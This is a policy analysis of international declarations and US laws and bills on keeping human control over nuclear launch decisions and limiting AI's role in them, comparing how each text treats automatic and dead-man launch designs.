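On 16 February 2023, at a conference in The Hague on military uses of AI, the State Department released a political declaration for other states to endorse. Its nuclear clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, repeats the joint promise almost word for word but replaces "we will maintain" with "States should maintain". The clause was one of 12 points, according to The Independent. Members of the U.S. Congress who wanted to keep AI out of launch decisions cited it that May in the findings of their bill.

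The joint paper listed the clause among measures against nuclear war, and there it covered every kind of automation. The clause was still general when it moved to a declaration about military AI, but a government could reasonably read it more narrowly there, as covering only AI.

By November 2023 the clause was gone, and the final version, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), does not mention nuclear weapons. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed it. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, two Pentagon officials, Steene and Jenks (2023), went through the text paragraph by paragraph but did not say why the nuclear clause was removed, although Steene had helped to develop the declaration. One guess is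 that a rule for one kind of weapon did not fit a goal they list for the declaration, which was to set norms that apply regardless of what a system does or how large its effects might be. Another is that some states without nuclear weapons were reluctant to endorse a sentence about how to use them properly.

The remaining provisions are general. Senior officials should oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", which must include anything connected to a nuclear launch, and states should have safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. That safeguard would be hard to apply to a dead-man system, which is built to act when communications fail, because nobody can switch it off over a broken link.

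The clause reappeared in September 2024 at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in Seoul. The summit's *Blueprint for Action* (REAIM, 2024) repeats the joint wording in full and calls it "especially crucial". It adds that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which suggests that someone involved worried about appearing to accept the weapons. The blueprint's commitment to human control is weak, because the endorsing states invited governments, companies, academics and others to *stress* its importance but did not promise to keep it.

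Still, more states than ever before endorsed the wording, including the United States, Britain, France, Pakistan and dozens of countries that have no nuclear weapons. China did not sign. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, identified the nuclear clause as one of three points that could help to develop norms for military AI. *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), by the news agency AFP, reported that the summit had agreed humans should make the key decisions on nuclear use. Most delegates surely meant that, but the clause covers the steps that inform and execute a decision, not the making of it.

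The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, again omitted the clause. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), does not mention nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent is a paragraph on decision-support systems, which should "support, not replace" human judgment, with a degree of human involvement "appropriate" to the context. A government could cite this paragraph against letting software choose the president's options, but hardly against a timer that triggers a launch unless the president vetoes it. The document also holds states and individuals accountable for omissions as well as actions, so a president who let the veto window run out would still be accountable for the launch. However, this accountability does not ensure that the president can prevent a launch.

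The endorsers said they were building on the Seoul text and wanted to put its principles into practice, so they did not repudiate its nuclear clause. But only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at first, and the United States and China did not, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. By late February there were 40 endorsers, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul text, according to RSIS (2026), which was unsure whether there would be another summit. The list kept by Spain's foreign ministry in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45, including Britain, France and Pakistan. Because the declaration had no nuclear clause, the American absence is little evidence of US nuclear policy.

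SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, noted in March 2025 that no international framework deals solely with AI and nuclear weapons. States have taken up the subject only within wider efforts on AI or on nuclear arms, so whether a document included the nuclear clause has depended on what else its negotiators wanted.

The three governments could have settled the matter by repeating their promise together. In September 2025 the European Leadership Network (2025), a group that works on European security, proposed that they write another joint paper for the treaty conference, this time on "fail-safe" measures, safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's list of pledges, last reviewed in July 2026, includes no new joint statement. Instead, each government addressed the subject separately in its national report. The Trump administration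 returned to the American phrase "in the loop", and France referred to the 2022 text.

At the 2026 conference, the European Union paid more attention to the joint promise than the states that had made it, welcoming it by name and quoting its wording. In her speech on disarmament on 1 May, the French ambassador set out a five-point plan that began with reducing strategic risks, but she mentioned neither AI nor human control (Lazar-Sury, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Anne Lazar-Sury*). The French minister's speech was similar. France was about to take over the chair of the P5 process, the regular talks among the treaty's five nuclear powers, and the minister listed what it would support there: measures to reduce strategic risks, a halt to producing material for bombs, the nuclear test ban, talks on strategic stability and more transparency. France could raise human control under the first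 of these.

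## "The decision to use nuclear weapons": the American and Chinese leaders in 2024

China did not sign the Seoul blueprint of September 2024, but Xi Jinping accepted a shorter promise two months later. He met Joe Biden in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The leaders issued no joint document, so the Lima statement exists only in the separate summaries of the talks that each government published.

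According to the White House summary of their meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a much broader commitment in 2022, covering every critical step in informing and executing a decision rather than the decision alone.

### The wording in English and Chinese

The Chinese text appeared in a report by Han and Yang for the state news agency Xinhua. Its nuclear clause, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, most naturally means that the two countries "should maintain human control over the decision on the use of nuclear weapons". The grammar also allows a broader commitment, that they should uphold *the decision that humans control the use* of nuclear weapons, which would put humans in control of the use itself. Chinese officials ruled out this second reading in their own English summary, the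 Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), which has the same wording as the American one, "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

About three and a half hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted a second English text by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The four versions differ mainly in the text around the nuclear commitment.

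| Version | How it introduces the commitment | What surrounds it |
|---|---|---|
| American summary | The leaders "affirmed the need" | Its own sentence in the paragraph on AI, followed by one on developing military AI prudently |
| Chinese summary, in Chinese | The two countries "should" | The last clause of a sentence about governing AI, with nothing on military AI |
| Chinese summary, in English | The leaders "stressed the need" | Its own sentence at the end of the paragraph on AI, with nothing on military AI |
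| Chinese spokesperson's overview | The leaders "affirmed the need" | The same sentence also calls for prudence in military AI |

Since the overview is very close to the American paragraph, China had probably accepted the point about military AI as well, even though the ministry left it out of the main summary.

In all four versions, the nuclear commitment appears among remarks about AI but does not itself mention AI. Read literally, it covers every kind of automation. The surrounding remarks make it easier to argue that the commitment covers only AI than it was for the American posture review of 2022, where the promise came at the end of a paragraph about accidents. This narrower reading is easiest to defend in Chinese, because the clause is part of a sentence that begins with AI governance. Xinhua's English-language report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation*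 (2024), made that reading explicit by saying that the leaders stressed the need for human control, "instead of AI", over the decision. An official who wanted to build an automatic launch system out of simple switches could therefore argue that the Lima commitment did not apply to it.

### Sullivan's briefing

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the statement to reporters in Lima the same day. According to the White House transcript, he said it was the first time the two governments had made this statement and that it concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine".

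When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He thought human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was a good place to start because it was a "straightforward proposition".

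By this account, the White House valued the statement because China had joined it, and did not expect either side to change what it was doing. This may be why the wording is so general. The negotiators were not trying to settle a dispute about a particular system. Sullivan did not discuss what would happen if a leader decided in advance to use nuclear weapons and then lost contact with the forces.

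Sullivan also told reporters that the summary would present the point "as an agreement", but the summary uses the word "affirmed". Brookings, a research institution in Washington, judges that the mutual declaration did not amount to a formal agreement. That seems right, since neither leader signed anything and neither summary sets out a way to check what the other side does. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it puts them, from risk reduction, which concerns practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. The Lima declaration belonged to the second category, and he would not predict any further steps. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who was to take office in two months, would carry the agreement out, he answered, "No, obviously not."

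### How China came to accept it

The idea of seeking a Chinese commitment dates to Eric Schmidt's commission on AI in 2021. Before the Seoul summit, the White House had disclosed one Chinese refusal to commit, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

Biden and Xi had agreed to work on AI risk when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks covered AI's risks, its global governance and other matters of mutual concern, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The two governments also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations in 2024.

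In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had refused to sign in Seoul and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan said that was a question for Beijing. The reporter pressed him, remarking that the two sides had obviously negotiated the sentence beforehand. Sullivan did not dispute this and said only that they had not had this agreement at Woodside and now they did.

The simplest explanation is that China had to commit to less in Lima than it would have in Seoul. A government that signed the Seoul text would have had to consider its warning network and launch crews, which the Lima sentence leaves out. But China may also have disliked the Seoul document for reasons unrelated to its nuclear clause, since it also stayed out of the A Coruña declaration, which has no such clause. Or Xi may have preferred to make the commitment directly to an American president. Biden had only weeks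 left in office, and expectations for the meeting were modest, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) pointed out.

China also has an older argument for avoiding nuclear talks with Washington, which is that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The Lima sentence did not conflict with that position, because it limits no weapons and requires no inspections. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* still called the sentence a big victory for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks.

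Another possible reason is China's no-first-use policy. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Neither of the foreign ministry's accounts of Lima mentions this policy, so its influence on the negotiations is guesswork. Chinese officials may have seen little need to promise that a human would decide whether to start a nuclear war, because China had already promised not to start one.

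China's no-first-use policy both strengthens and weakens the case for a dead-man design. A state that will only retaliate must be able to do so after an attack that may have killed its leaders, so it has a strong reason to prepare for losing contact with them. But an automatic launch set off by a cut cable or a false warning would be first use, which would break China's older promise whether or not it broke the one made in Lima. For China, no-first-use is therefore a clearer objection to a mistaken launch than the Lima commitment is, but it does not forbid a system that could cause one.

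### Control over the decision, and nothing else

Suppose that software analyzes data from China's or America's warning sensors, reports that missiles are on their way, and recommends a strike. No officer checks the report. The president looks at the screen for a minute and agrees. The software then sends out the order and fires the missiles without any crew. This appears consistent with the Lima sentence, because a human made the decision. It would break the American promise of 2022, because no human is in the loop for judging the warning or carrying out the order.

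One objection is that a leader who relies on a false report controls the decision in name only. This is a reasonable point about control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably agree, but it is weaker as an interpretation of the Lima sentence. If the negotiators had wanted to cover the information behind a decision, they could have used suitable wording from Seoul that was only two months old.

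The same gap affects dead-man designs. In the earlier example, the president changes their mind at hour 5 but cannot get through to cancel the automatic launch. A defender of this system would have to explain, under the American promise, why nobody was in the loop when it carried out the launch. The Lima sentence requires no such explanation, because the president decided at hour 0 and everything after that was execution. The lenient reading, on which a decision made in advance is enough, is therefore harder to exclude under the Lima sentence.

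Supporters of the strict reading, which requires a human act after the triggering event, can still appeal to two words:

- **"Maintain".** If human control over the decision has to last, it should still have existed at hour 5, when the president wanted to cancel and could not. A defender would answer that the leaders promised to maintain a practice, that of having humans make these decisions, and not to keep each decision open until the missiles leave.
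- **"Decision".** Deciding to use nuclear weapons arguably includes deciding that the time to use them has come. The president decided what should happen after an attack, but it was the equipment that registered an hour of silence and treated it as one. When the cause was a cut cable, no human had ever judged that the situation called for nuclear weapons.

The second argument is stronger but not conclusive. A farmer who sets a trap has decided to use it, even if the farmer is asleep when it catches an animal. The broader meaning of the Chinese clause would better support the strict reading, because the *use* of a weapon happens at launch, but China's own translation makes that meaning hard to rely on.

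| Design | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Veto window | Ruled out | Allowed, even if the leader sleeps through the countdown |
| Delegation on silence | Allowed | Allowed, since any human may make the decision |
| Sealed orders | Allowed | Allowed |

Sealed orders pass the strict test even if the letter orders the commander to fire. The commander acts after the silence, as the strict reading requires, although that act only carries out a decision already made. A test that required a new decision after the triggering event would reject such a letter and accept only one that left the choice to the commander.

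On either reading, the Lima sentence excludes a machine that decides for itself whether to start or join a nuclear war, without conditions set by a leader. A harder case is Lowther and McGiffin's American dead hand, in which software would choose among responses that the president had already approved. If the software only matched an attack to the one response approved for it, the lenient reading would allow the system. If the software weighed several approved responses, it would be making part of the decision, and the system would be hard to reconcile with Lima on any reading.

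### Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi have met several times since Trump returned to office. At their meeting in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. The two sides did not discuss it in depth and held no follow-up talks in the months afterward, according to CNAS (2026), an American security research group. Writing shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, CNAS urged him to reaffirm the commitment to human control and to have working-level experts discuss the use of AI in nuclear operations.

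In Beijing, the two presidents agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. Trump said afterwards that he had received "a very positive response" on nuclear arms, but he did not want to say that anybody had committed to anything. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* noted that China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit. The minister instead announced an understanding on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), used much the same phrase. Strategic stability usually means a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first, but in this phrase it describes the whole relationship, including trade.

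*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had held the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term by the time Xi came to Washington in September. The presidents agreed to establish a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the Chinese account of their talks, Xi told Trump that AI should be "always under human control", a phrase Stan (2026) used in the headline of a report on the visit. That principle applies to AI in general, so it would cover AI software that launched missiles but not a simple timer that launched them.

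The closest thing to a new commitment came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the agreement in a television interview the next day. In one version he gave, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI). In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

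Both versions cover more than nuclear weapons, and the second also covers more than the decision. A nuclear strike is certainly a major military operation, and it is launched when the missiles leave, so an automatic system that fired them with nobody present would be harder to reconcile with those words than with the Lima sentence. In other ways, Bessent's account is weaker than the Lima sentence. A human who is "involved" may have no control, and in the first version the AI makes the decision. Bessent was also speaking only about AI, and from memory, on television. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

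On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also joined Vladimir Putin of Russia in a declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. They mentioned neither AI nor human control. The declaration would have been an obvious place for Trump and Xi to repeat the Lima sentence formally, with Russia joining in. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

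### What Chinese and American experts want to add

Chinese officials still speak about military AI in general terms. At the A Coruña summit, Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official, presented China's concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, as Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) records.

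Sun Chenghao, a contributor to the Tsinghua collection, describes the Lima statement as a consensus that nuclear weapons should always be under human control, and says it drew "a clear red line". His description is broader than the statement itself, because control over the weapons would include the time between a decision and a launch. It is closer to the British pledge of 2022 than to the sentence that Xi affirmed. An expert's paraphrase does not bind the Chinese government, but this one suggests that the broader idea is acceptable to express in Beijing.

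Sun proposes that China and the United States persuade other nuclear powers to adopt the principle, and names Britain, France and Russia. Adopting it would be a step backwards for Britain and France, which had already promised more. He also wants to extend the principle to other strategic weapons with a strong deterrent effect, but does not say which ones.

Sun's most useful suggestion is to divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for the risks at each. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control "unrealistic" and thinks the two countries should also consider its benefits, so they would have to agree on which uses to forbid. Going through the steps would force them to say whether the warning before a decision and the execution after it also need a human. Sun doubts that the governments are ready for this, because nuclear forces are too secret,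 neither side could easily verify what the other did, and there is little trust. For now, he would leave the details to unofficial meetings between scholars and retired officers.

Such meetings already exist. Brookings and Tsinghua have held 14 rounds of an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", and describes it as a place to test ideas before governments have settled their positions. Brookings has also published a proposal for exchanges that would not be negotiations. Each side would describe how it identifies and reduces a specific risk that both recognize, give the other regular updates, and perhaps agree to make contact between updates if something urgent happened. Any resulting understandings could stop short of formal commitments, and Brookings cites the Lima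 understanding as an example. False warnings would suit this format because both countries have reason to fear them and could discuss how they check an alarm without revealing their war plans. Arrangements for when leaders cannot be reached would be harder to discuss, because explaining them would show an enemy what a decapitation strike could achieve.

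## "Positive human actions" and outright bans: American law and bills

A president can drop a predecessor's promise, but an act of Congress stays in force until Congress changes it. So far Congress has enacted one provision on the human role in a nuclear launch, section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. That act, one of the yearly laws that set military policy, became law in December 2024.

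AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the wording. In subsection (b), Congress declared it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and named three of them:

- the functioning of the weapons;
- the validation of messages from those in command;
- the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons.

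The third item is less compatible with dead-man designs than any other official formula. Congress did not define a positive action, but the term ordinarily means something a person does rather than something they fail to do. It also recalls positive control, the older rule that forces hold back without a valid order. Under a veto window, the missiles launch if nobody presses a button to stop them. A president who deliberately lets the countdown run out may have consented to the launch but has still taken no positive action, so the dispute over whether silence can count as consent doesn't matter here.

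The automatic launch in the earlier example also fails the requirement, because nobody does anything between the loss of the link and the departure of the missiles. A defender could argue that when the officer switched the system on at the president's order, that was a positive human action in execution of a presidential decision. But under that reading, an action taken months before a launch would satisfy the requirement. Human action is required so that weapons stay where they are until somebody acts, and an armed system removes that assurance.

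The second safeguard covers a design that the third might not. Suppose an AI concludes that the leadership is dead, writes its own launch order and sends it to ordinary missile crews. The crews turn their keys, so there are positive human actions, but the message they validated did not come from anyone in command.

### What section 1638 leaves out

The policy restricts only the "use of artificial intelligence," so it would not cover an automatic launch system built from a timer and a relay. An opponent of such a system could still cite the section as evidence of American practice, because Congress treated the principle of positive human actions as one that already exists.

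The third safeguard also covers only the execution of the president's decisions. If an AI system misread warning data and this led the president to order a launch, the safeguard would still be met as long as crews carried out the order in the usual way. In subsection (a), Congress welcomed the use of AI to inform such decisions. It saw opportunities to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient, but asked for particular care that AI does not put critical strategic assets at greater risk.

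Finally, the section is a statement of policy. Its operative word is "should", although AGORA summarizes it as a requirement, and it contains no penalty, reporting duty or limit on spending. Such statements guide officials, and members of Congress can quote them at hearings, but they do not normally create enforceable duties.

The House version of the act contained a ban on funding, which the final act replaced with the statement of policy. The ban was the stronger measure, because officials break the law if they spend money on something Congress has forbidden but may only have to explain themselves if they depart from a policy. However, a ban tied to one year's money needs renewing, while the statement of policy has no end date.

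### The 2023 bill and its two definitions

Members of Congress had already proposed a permanent funding ban in 2023, when Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, three Democrats and a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill is now defunct, but it is still the most carefully defined of the proposals.

The bill before the U.S. Congress would bar the government from spending money in any fiscal year to use "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for that purpose. Despite the bill's title, this ban does not mention artificial intelligence. AI appears in a separate "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion, that AI should not make any decision to launch.

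Whether the ban applies depends on two definitions:

1. **Autonomous weapons system.** The bill borrowed the Pentagon's definition, which covers weapons that can both select and engage targets on their own after someone has switched them on. It fixed the meaning as of the day the bill became law, so the Pentagon could not later escape the ban by rewriting its directive.
2. **Meaningful human control.** This meant human control of two things: the selection and engagement of targets, and "the time, location, and manner of use".

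The second definition matters only if a system meets the first. Many dead-man designs would not meet the first, because a switch that fires an existing war plan does not select targets. They could fall outside the Pentagon's directive for the same reason. Lowther and McGiffin's American dead hand fits the first definition better, because its software would choose among approved responses, and so choose what to hit.

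If a system does count as autonomous, the word "time" in the second definition is a problem for anyone who relies on a decision made in advance. A president who arms an automatic launch system can settle the targets and the manner of use beforehand, but the launch happens an hour after contact is lost, whenever that may be. In the example, a construction crew with a digger in effect picks the moment. A defender could reply that the president controlled the time by choosing the rule. This is the lenient reading again, and it is less convincing for time than for targets, because the president might not know even the week in which the launch would come.

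The ban does not apply if a duty officer must turn a key before anything launches, because an operator has then intervened and the system is no longer autonomous. This is true whether the officer is free to refuse or turns the key whenever a light comes on. Turning the key by reflex might not meet the definition of meaningful human control, but that definition applies only to autonomous systems.

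This result is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' reasons, because an officer who simply responds to a light contributes neither compassion nor judgment. The sponsors' findings included an argument by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. The sponsors also called "human legal judgment" essential in nuclear command.

The ban would stop the government from spending money *to use* such a system for a launch, but it does not mention developing, building or testing one. The Pentagon could argue that it was free to install a complete dead hand, provided that it never switched the system on. Arming the system would presumably count as use. If it does not, the ban would first apply at the moment of launch, when a limit on federal spending would have little practical effect.

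### Slotkin and Gillibrand: keeping AI out of execution

In 2026 several senators, mostly Democrats, addressed the subject again in broader bills on military AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) on 17 March. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon".

Slotkin's ban is simpler than the 2023 ban and stronger in several ways. It applies regardless of how the targets were chosen. It forbids the use of AI outright, so an official cannot satisfy it by showing that some human had control. Section 1638 covers the execution of presidential decisions, but Slotkin's ban does not mention the president, so it would still apply if a general inherited launch authority and left AI to carry out the order.

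The lenient reading does not exempt an AI-run automatic launch from the ban. Even if the president made the decision at hour 0, everything the software did afterwards was execution, which the ban forbids.

Slotkin's bill is stricter about nuclear weapons than about autonomous weapons in general. The defense secretary could waive the general restriction on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time in extraordinary circumstances, but only after certifying that the weapon was no more likely than trained operators to act against a commander's intent. The secretary could not waive the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, however reliable the AI was.

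The bill's weak point is its definition of AI, which Slotkin took from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That act defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. It also describes such systems as perceiving an environment, turning what they perceive into models by automated analysis, and using those models to work out options. The first part alone might cover a timer, which in a loose sense "decides" that an hour has passed, but neither a timer connected to a relay nor a seismic sensor wired to close a switch above a certain reading does what the second part describes. An automatic launch system made of such parts would therefore be legal under the bill.

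Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act on 2 June. Her office said in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026) that the bill would absolutely forbid using AI to "select targets" for nuclear weapons or to "execute the launch".

Because the ban covers targeting, it would also apply in peacetime and could affect software that planners use routinely. Its reach would depend on the meaning of "select". The bill would let AI support analysis but not replace accountable human judgment, so a program that listed possible targets for a planner might be acceptable, while one that chose the final targets would not. The bill is in some tension with section 1638, in which Congress had welcomed AI as a way to make planning more efficient and reduce collateral damage.

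Gillibrand's proposal would allow other uses of AI in nuclear command and control if an undersecretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs approved each system in writing before the military put it into operation. Warning software would presumably need this approval.

### Coons and Reed: "autonomy" as well as AI

Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons holds the same position on the subcommittee that handles defense spending. Their bill is more favorable to the technology than the others, since it would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence" with continuous human oversight. It also contains a short list of prohibitions, the first of which bars the defense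 secretary from using "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon".

This ban differs from the others in its use of the word "autonomy". Coons and Reed defined it as a capability that "enables a particular action of a system to be automatic", or lets the system govern itself within set limits with minimal human oversight. A timer that closes a relay makes an action automatic, so this ban covers the cheap dead-man switch that Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bans would miss.

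But the ban applies only to the decision. A defender of automatic launch can again argue that the president made the decision at hour 0 and used the timer only to carry it out. The wording does not rule this out, though the argument is somewhat harder to make than under the Lima statement, which was about the decision to *use* nuclear weapons. A decision to *initiate the launch* sounds more like a choice to start it now, and in an automatic system the equipment determines when the launch starts.

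Under a broad reading, the words "for the decision" would outlaw even the automatic satellites that warn a president of an attack, so the sponsors must have meant that a machine may not *make* the decision.

Another part of the bill might cover a case that the ban misses. The secretary would have to design autonomy and AI so that human operators can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In the case of the cut cable, the president can no longer do that. But a defender of the system could argue that the operator is a technician beside the machine, who has an off switch but doesn't know that the president wants to cancel. The defender could also argue that the bill exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from this design rule, though not from the nuclear ban, and that this might describe a device that only transmits a launch order.

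The nuclear ban has its own exception, "except as may be provided in another statute". A later Congress could authorize an automatic launch system even without these words, so they may add little. The danger is that an administration would cite vague language as permission, such as a line funding a command system able to respond under all conditions.

### The Senate committee's draft and the House bill

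Liang reports that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of the Coons–Reed text into the draft defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. The table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a section 1647 with the same heading as the main section of the Coons–Reed bill. The committee's version bars these technologies from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang calls the prohibition categorical and notes that it omits Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting.

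The committee added the word "detonation", which also appears in Slotkin's bill, and may have outlawed the fuzes in modern warheads by doing so. A modern warhead explodes when its fuze registers a preset condition, such as a certain height above the ground. Because the fuze acts automatically, it has "autonomy" if the committee kept the Coons–Reed definition. The ban would then cover the fuze if meeting a preset condition counts as a decision.

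This helps people who favor the lenient reading, because they can say that a dead-man timer, like a fuze, merely carries out a decision somebody made earlier. A good reply is that a fuze works inside an attack that people have already chosen to begin, while the timer begins one. But this reply depends on an idea the drafters left unstated. They could have avoided the difficulty by requiring a human to order the launch after the event that prompts it.

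The draft also has rules on human oversight that draw on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. Under the committee's rules, according to Liang, a system must allow operators to supervise it, intervene and take manual control, and must keep records of how it selects targets. A machine built to act when it receives no human communication would have difficulty meeting these requirements. However, the rules seem to be written for autonomous weapons, and a switch that fires an existing war plan may not count as one.

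In the House committee's bill, H.R. 8800, no heading among the provisions on AI or on nuclear forces mentions AI and nuclear launch, according to Bill Sponsor's list of the bill's contents. Section 1524 would update policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and a clause in that section or a floor amendment could still address nuclear launch. If neither does, the Senate now has the stronger text, whereas in 2024 the House wanted the stronger text.

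Getting either version into law has been slow. MeriTalk reported that the House committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9 on 12 June. The Senate bill was placed on the calendar three days later, according to GovInfo's *S. 4784 (RS)* (2026). LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that on 14 July a motion to limit debate, so that the Senate could take up the bill, failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed.

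By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate bill had not moved beyond committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged lawmakers to put "robust guardrails" into the act. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number. As of early December 2026, no compromise text appears to be public, so this report treats the Senate committee's ban as a proposal.

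Its prospects are hard to judge. Republicans on the committee accepted it, which suggests that few senators object to the principle. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, with the House more eager to help industry and the Senate at times more rigid. Negotiators may therefore argue over the AI rules as a whole, and could keep the nuclear sentence, cut it back as happened in 2024, or drop it as part of a bargain about something else.

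### Timers, software and keys

| Text | Technology covered | Stage covered | Exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638(b), in force | AI | Execution of the president's decisions, with two other safeguards | None stated | None; a statement of policy |
| 2023 bill, defunct | Autonomous weapons systems, with or without AI | Launching, and selecting or engaging targets | Systems under meaningful human control | No federal money for the banned use |
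| Slotkin | AI | Execution of a launch or detonation | None; the bill's waiver does not apply | Direct ban on the Defense Department |
| Gillibrand | AI | Selecting targets and executing a launch | None; her office calls the ban absolute | Direct ban, plus senior approval for other AI in nuclear command |
| Coons and Reed | Autonomy and AI | Decision to initiate a launch | Another statute | Direct ban on the defense secretary |
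| Senate committee | Autonomy and AI | Decision to initiate a launch or detonation | None that Liang reports | Direct ban |

These texts nearly always treat an automatic launch and a veto window the same way, because neither requires anyone to act. They also treat delegation on silence and sealed orders alike. The result depends on whether the designer uses AI.

| Text | Automatic launch or veto window, using a timer and relay | Automatic launch or veto window, run by AI | Delegation on silence, or sealed orders |
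|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638(b) | Not covered | Contrary to policy | Consistent |
| 2023 bill | Not covered if planners chose the targets | Barred if the software chooses the targets, unless advance instructions count as control | Not covered, since a person must act |
| Slotkin | Not covered | Barred | Allowed, if AI does not carry out the launch |
| Gillibrand | Not covered | Barred | Allowed, if AI neither picks the targets nor carries out the launch |
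| Coons and Reed | Barred on the strict reading, allowed on the lenient one | The same | Allowed |
| Senate committee | Probably the same as Coons and Reed | Probably the same as Coons and Reed | Allowed |

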